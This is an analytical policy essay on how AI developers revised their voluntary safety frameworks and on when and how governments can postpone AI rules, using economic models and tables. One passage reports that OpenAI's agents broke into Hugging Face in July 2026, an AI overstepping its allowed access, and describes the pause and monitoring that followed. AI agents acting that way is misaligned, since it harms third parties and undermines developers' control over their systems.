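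Some of Anthropic's other revisions had little to do with politics. According to its own review, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put its third level of safeguards into use, Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard, explaining that the main dangers at that stage didn't depend on employees stealing a model. The explanation may be right, but the timing suggests that companies examine a commitment most closely when it is about to become burdensome.

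### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised version, a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", but didn't specify the comparison. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary.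 OpenAI's announcement mentioned competitors but not the prospects for regulation.

Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and warned that together they could lower standards across the industry. If each developer allows itself 10 percent more risk than the riskiest model already on sale, the accepted risk rises by 61 percent after five releases. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this if it applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

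Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and has revised it three times. Stelling and colleagues argue that the September 2025 revision made it vaguer. One threshold had covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also stopped naming the councils that oversee these decisions, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper because they single out the most critical threats.

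In April 2026 Google DeepMind strengthened its framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company began to track some risks earlier and, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals, raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

### A break-in and a slowdown

OpenAI's most expensive act of restraint followed an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed those tasks under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of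 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

Besides the break-in, a promise OpenAI made in 2025 may have contributed to the slowdown. Its own framework required safeguards during development if a model might have Critical hacking abilities, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied simply reacting to the break-in. OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

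The table compares the main changes with the prospects for federal safety rules at the time.

| Date | Change | Direction | Federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widened its exception for unsafe rivals | Weaker | Biden's executive order in force |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause on rivals | Weaker | Trump had rescinded Biden's order |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer | Weaker | No bill close to passing |
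| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but added risk reports | Mostly weaker | Trump had ordered a challenge to state laws |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind tightened security | Stronger | White House plan with no clear route through Congress |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slowed training and expanded monitoring | Stronger | Some bills through one House committee |

Three of the four weaker entries date from a time when federal rules looked unlikely, as predicted, but so do both of the stronger entries. The White House accord fits the prediction better, because the companies signed it in the same month that senators were discussing a binding law.

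OpenAI's slowdown could also have been a response to the threat of regulation, because accidents make regulation more likely. The company could have foreseen that officials would respond, and the EU's AI Office sent its formal requests for information later that August. Since the accident and the greater threat of regulation came at the same time, it is impossible to tell which OpenAI was responding to.

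### Outside evaluators and a limit on capability

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine their work much more closely. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

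No federal law required these agreements, and none was close to passing. A company that wanted only to look careful could have given an auditor much less access. The agreements are therefore strong evidence against the idea that developers promise little when regulation is unlikely.

The accord and the state laws make the problem smaller. Anthropic made its announcement 16 days after promising the White House an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. OpenAI's agreements came after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The accord and the Illinois law may explain why the companies brought in outsiders, but they don't explain why Anthropic gave METR so much access.

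On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction.

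Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expected such a limit to lead developers to use more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

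Altman and Brockman's proposal is weaker evidence of restraint than the evaluators are. OpenAI would be bound only if its competitors agreed, so it gave up little by making the offer. The offer resembles what Hassabis and Amodei said in January about pausing if everyone else did. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the proposal, which makes it harder to treat the proposal as unrelated to regulation.

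### Other reasons to make a promise

State laws turn some promises in the frameworks into duties, which a company can no longer drop when the politics change. But they also lead companies to separate legal compliance from their voluntary plans. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Anthropic has a similar document. Both companies keep their more ambitious plans in their voluntary frameworks.

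California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company facing that fine has a reason to promise less or to make its promises vaguer. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. The xAI and Google DeepMind revisions both came shortly before California enacted its law in September 2025. There is no evidence that the bill caused them, but if it did, companies weakened their voluntary commitments in response to a more credible threat of regulation.

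Companies may also make the promises that benefit them most. In Stelling and colleagues' scores, a company that adopted the best existing commitments would reach 74 percent on security and 40 percent on safeguards against misuse. Good security protects a developer's most valuable property as well as the public. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was only 6 percent. Researchers know much less about how to prevent that, which may explain the low score just as well as commercial motives do.

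Voluntary commitments are also addressed to developers' own employees. Anthropic wrote that it wanted its policy to force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it credits the policy with better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. Safety-minded staff can also cite a published promise to colleagues who want to release sooner. Their influence doesn't depend on what Congress is doing. OpenAI's employees showed some of that influence when their protests helped stop Brockman's second political donation.

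Finally, a developer may make a promise in the hope that it will become law. Anthropic hoped that frameworks like its own would inform legislation, and California, New York and the EU now require developers to write them. Pre-emptive self-regulation has the opposite aim, to avoid a law, but in both cases an outsider would see a company promising more than the law requires. A company that writes the first version of a rule may also get a rule that suits it better than it suits its rivals, as the limits on CFCs suited DuPont.

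### Fifteen documents from three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued 15 versions of their main frameworks between September 2023 and July 2026. These amount to fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence, because nine are Anthropic's, several of those made only minor changes, and the companies borrowed from one another. A federal safety law remained unlikely from early 2025 until September 2026, so the threat of one can't explain why some promises weakened in that period and others became stronger.

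The companies' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, because blaming rivals and the government for a weaker promise is more comfortable than admitting that the old one would have cost too much to keep. Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the behaviour of rivals into their rules, which they would have had little reason to do if a law already held everyone to the same standard. No one knows how much stronger their promises would be under such a law.

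The coming Congress offers a better test. Researchers could compare versions of each framework from before and after a major AI bill advances or fails, using raters who don't know which came first. If developers make commitments to prevent regulation, they should strengthen those commitments as soon as the bill starts to look likely to pass, especially on the points it covers. If they mainly fear falling behind, they should change little until the law binds their rivals.

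## When is it right to postpone a rule, and how can it be done without rewarding the unprepared?

Developers' voluntary promises would matter less if governments regulated immediately, but an early rule may burden a harmless product or require a safeguard that doesn't work. Waiting avoids those mistakes only if the government learns something in time and can still undo any harm done in the meantime.

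### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a new kind of AI product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm of 100 a year. A rule would prevent the harm but cost firms 30 a year. The table shows the expected cost to society over five years, counting both harm and compliance.

| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopts the rule now and keeps it | 150 |
| Waits a year, learns whether the product is harmful, then decides | 110 |
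| Waits a year, learns nothing, then adopts the rule | 170 |
| Waits a year and learns, but can no longer stop the harm | 250 |
| Adopts the rule now and drops it after a year if the product is harmless | 90 |

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Waiting and learning saves 40 here, because half the time firms never have to comply. The saving disappears if the government learns nothing during the year, and waiting becomes the worst choice if the harm is irreversible.

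Adopting a rule and reviewing it after a year has fewer drawbacks than postponing it, so the case for waiting also needs a reason why the government couldn't do that. Rules may be hard to repeal once firms and officials have built their work around them, or it may be impossible to learn about the product while the rule restricts it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors already using it would then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

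In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of lying ahead and would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when improvement is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The opposite holds if the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

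These results support delaying the use of a risky technology, which is nearly the opposite of delaying the rules on it. Firms in the model adopt too early when left alone because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better by letting firms in low-damage sectors decide when to adopt and barring adoption in other sectors until a set date. They mention the EU's list of high-risk uses as an example. The EU sets conditions on those uses instead of barring them, but postponing the conditions still frees the uses that would be held back longest in the model.

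Their numbers also show that a government may learn little from a short wait. After 16 months without a disaster, the estimated chance that one lies ahead would fall only from 20 to 19 percent. A government could learn about hiring tools much faster, but it would have to study them, for instance by auditing a few hundred.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) examined what happens if people learn about harms mainly through use. In that case, faster adoption can be better if society can reverse it. Many developers think about AI this way. Sam Altman said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

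*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a way to learn from use without exposing everyone. A developer can release a product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, and a larger test is more likely to reveal harm. In the model, the developer expects less harm than the public does and counts only the harm it suffers itself. It therefore releases some products that should stay off the market and tests others on too many people.

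Making the developer pay for the damage doesn't solve this, because the developer may expect less damage than the regulator does. Suppose a product would earn 100 and the regulator expects it to cause harm of 150, but the developer expects only 60. The developer still releases it, because it expects a profit of 40 after paying for the damage. A company that can't pay more than it has earned will be even less careful. The regulator could instead charge a tax on each user in advance, but it can't tell how optimistic each developer is. With any single tax rate, the most optimistic developers test on too many people and the most pessimistic on too few.

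In the model, the best policy is for the regulator to cap the size of the test, then use the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. Each decision is the best one when the regulator makes it, so the policy doesn't depend on a promise that the regulator would later regret. But it assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm and that lobbying doesn't sway the regulator.

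Britain's financial regulator has run limited trials of this kind since 2015, and more than 50 others have copied it. The EU planned similar trials for AI, called "sandboxes", but postponed them. They are now due only four months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply, so the authorities will have learned little from them by then.

A government could also let the courts handle harm through liability until it knows enough to write a rule. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that liability works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. This is a good argument for waiting where developers judge the risks well and can pay for the damage. However, the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive. Uncertain liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent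 after it became possible that product liability might be extended.

### The wrong standard, and the wrong firm

An early rule may also lock in a standard that engineers soon outgrow. For frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that governments encourage companies to develop their risk management quickly, rather than prescribe the details or wait for the practice to mature. It also advised critics to look at how often companies revise their safety frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used revisions to weaken some of their commitments. A law could require companies to publish and follow a framework but let them change its methods, as long as they justify any change that lowers protection.

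In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity. This is better than simply waiting, because a government that uses the extra time to hire testers and collect incident reports will know more when it decides.

Early rules can also favour incumbents. A compliance cost of 10 is 1 percent of revenue for a firm that earns 1,000 and 20 percent for one that earns 50. But a legislature can exempt small firms, as New York did in its frontier AI law. Postponement can favour incumbents too if it comes with a legacy exemption. In the earlier hiring-tool example, an established vendor with an exempt product saves 20 over five years, while a start-up that enters after the deadline has to pay.

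A company also can't follow a technical standard that nobody has written. But a missing standard justifies postponing only the duties that depend on it. A company doesn't need a committee to define an adequate risk assessment before it can keep records, report serious incidents and tell people when it is using AI to judge them.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a further reason to get a rule right before it takes effect. They model a market in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, another firm adapts it into a product, and the two share the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product. Both firms can improve safety, but each improvement costs more than the last. The table applies their equations to two firms with equal costs that split the revenue equally, with figures multiplied by 100.

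| Minimum safety required | Safety added by model developer | Safety added by product firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 19 | 19 |
| 40 for the product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 for the model | 50 | 25 | 75 | 13 | 31 |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Postponing a weak rule that applies only to the product would do good, because such a rule makes the product less safe. The model developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows that the product firm must reach a safety level of 40 anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of their model, there is always a rule just below the unregulated level of safety that has this effect, provided that both firms get some of the revenue.

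A rule that binds both firms can leave both better off, because each wants the other to spend more on safety but cannot trust it to do so without one.

The EU's postponement looks most like the third row, since the duties for general-purpose AI models apply and those for high-risk products don't yet. In the model, the postponement lowers safety from 100 to 75 and helps the product firm at the AI developer's expense. The comparison is loose, because the EU's duties for AI models mostly concern documentation and large-scale risks rather than the safety of a hiring tool. The model also includes only the firms' profits and the product's safety, and leaves out harm to other people.

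### When time makes AI safer

People who favor postponing rules on frontier AI often hope that researchers will use the extra time to find ways to control the models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines the value of that time when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In the paper, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. What it learns about safety makes every later model less dangerous.

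Extra time helps only if someone uses it to learn. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing the lab enough to delay its final model by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

Gan also asks when a lab should pause for a year to work on safety. If it starts at once, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting is clearly worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what the lab learns early goes out of date. The best time to start is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30 percent for an immediate start.

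Waiting too long can do much more harm. In the main scenario, an extra month of safety research at the usual level does more harm than good from about month 16 of the 18, because the existing model is already dangerous by then and little of the later danger remains to be prevented. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75 percent, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Even so, a government that delays a limit on frontier research to learn more should be able to say what it expects to learn and when.

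### Delaying rules to keep the lead

Some politicians and companies want to delay rules for a different reason. They argue that whichever country leads in AI can set the rules later, so a country that regulates first may lose the chance to regulate at all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, though by September 2026 he was calling for slower development.

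In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri sums up this plan as "win first, tidy up later". The plan makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow developers noticeably, and the lead adds more security than the lack of rules takes away. Abiri rejects all three premises.

Abiri's best evidence is on how long a lead lasts. On one public ranking of chatbots, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But a public ranking leaves out any stronger models that companies haven't released, so the real gap may have been wider.

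A short lead is also easy to lose, so the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends largely on how much a rule slows developers. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. If a rule slowed frontier developers by 5 percent, postponing it for 16 months would save them about 24 days. If it slowed them by half, the same postponement would save them eight months, which could be the whole lead.

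Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is a reasonable guide to the effects of duties such as reporting incidents, but a poor guide to those of a cap on research speed, which is meant to slow developers down.

The third premise depends on what a country could do with a few months' advantage. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead were decisive, for example by producing a breakthrough in defence. But if rivals get the same dangerous abilities a few months later, the country has taken a lasting risk for a temporary benefit. Nobody can settle from past data whether a lead would be decisive, and this uncertainty is the strongest reason to seek an agreement with the rival before imposing a very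 strict limit.

Competition with foreign developers is a weak reason to postpone most of the rules that governments have postponed. For example, a duty to test hiring software for bias doesn't slow the training of a frontier model. It also applies to foreign firms that sell the software in the EU, so it gives them no advantage there.

When one government delays or loosens its AI rules, it also gives politicians elsewhere an excuse to argue that their own country must do the same. China, for example, dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

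### Six ways to design a postponement

A government that postpones a rule can still protect firms that prepared and keep the next deadline credible. The table compares six ways to design a postponement, most of which a government can combine.

| Design | Effect on belief in the deadline | Effect on firms that prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final date | Strengthens it if only a new law can move the date | They know when rivals will have to comply |
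| Date triggered by finished standards | Firms may trust the condition but can't predict the date | They avoid redoing work but may wait indefinitely |
| Interim duties | Firms see the government enforcing something | Rivals have to spend money now too |
| Milestones | Firms that fall behind have most to fear | Rivals get extra time only if they make progress |
| Credit for early compliance | Little, unless firms receive it before the deadline | Makes up some or all of their loss |
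| Short or absent legacy exemption | Can weaken it if many products would have to leave the market | Rivals can't escape the rule by releasing early |

A fixed date is the easiest to plan for, but it may arrive before the standards are ready. The government must then enforce an unclear rule or move the date again. It can prepare by stating in the law what happens if the standards are late. For example, a firm that follows the latest published draft could be exempt from fines for a year.

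A trigger that starts the rule once the standards are finished removes that problem, but it gives industry a reason to slow the standards. In the earlier preparation example, a 16-month delay saves an unprepared firm 1.2. If a hundred firms are in this position, the delay is worth 120 to them in total, and a few experts raising objections in the committee may be enough to cause it. A final date that applies whether or not the standards are finished limits how much firms can gain from delay.

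A rule can take effect on a fixed date, whatever the quality of the standards by then, or wait for a trigger, which leaves the date uncertain. Gan's model involves a similar choice. Fixing how a lab divides its computing power keeps development on a predictable schedule but lets the danger vary. Capping the danger makes the schedule less predictable, because the delay to development can grow from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected.

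Interim duties can reduce the reward for waiting, as the interim limits on car emissions did. If preparation costs 10 and a firm must spend 4 of that immediately, delaying the rest saves it 0.7, compared with 1.2 for delaying everything. Duties such as incident reporting also give the government the information it is waiting for. However, it is hard to find a useful first step. Record-keeping is easy to require, but a firm can keep excellent records and still use a biased hiring tool. A government under pressure may also let the interim duty become permanent.

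Tying extensions to milestones worked reasonably well for American railways, where inspectors could see whether a company had installed its equipment. An AI vendor could similarly be required to list its high-risk systems and publish test results before it gets more time. But someone has to check those results, and the EU's national authorities were also behind schedule. If the milestones are too easy, companies will treat the extended deadline as the real one, as the railways did.

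Credit for early compliance can compensate firms directly. In the earlier example, a firm that prepared for the EU's original date lost 1.2, or 5.6 if the new standards forced it to redo half its work. The firm would avoid most of the larger loss if the regulator accepted its existing assessment for several years, but a product that had been poorly assessed would then be protected even if it was poor. A promise of credit after the deadline is also worth little to a firm that doubts the deadline will hold. Public agencies could reward early compliance sooner by buying only compliant products from the original date, although this would not help vendors that sell only to private companies.

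Legacy exemptions need an end date. The vendor that would spend 6 to rush out its hiring tool saves 20 under an exemption that lasts the product's whole life. If the exemption lasted one year, the vendor would save only 2 and have no reason to hurry. Abolishing the exemption would remove the incentive to rush, but every existing product would have to comply on the same day. That could leave so many firms unprepared that the government postpones the rule again. A limited exemption avoids both problems. The EU already has one for public authorities and could set an end date for private firms too.
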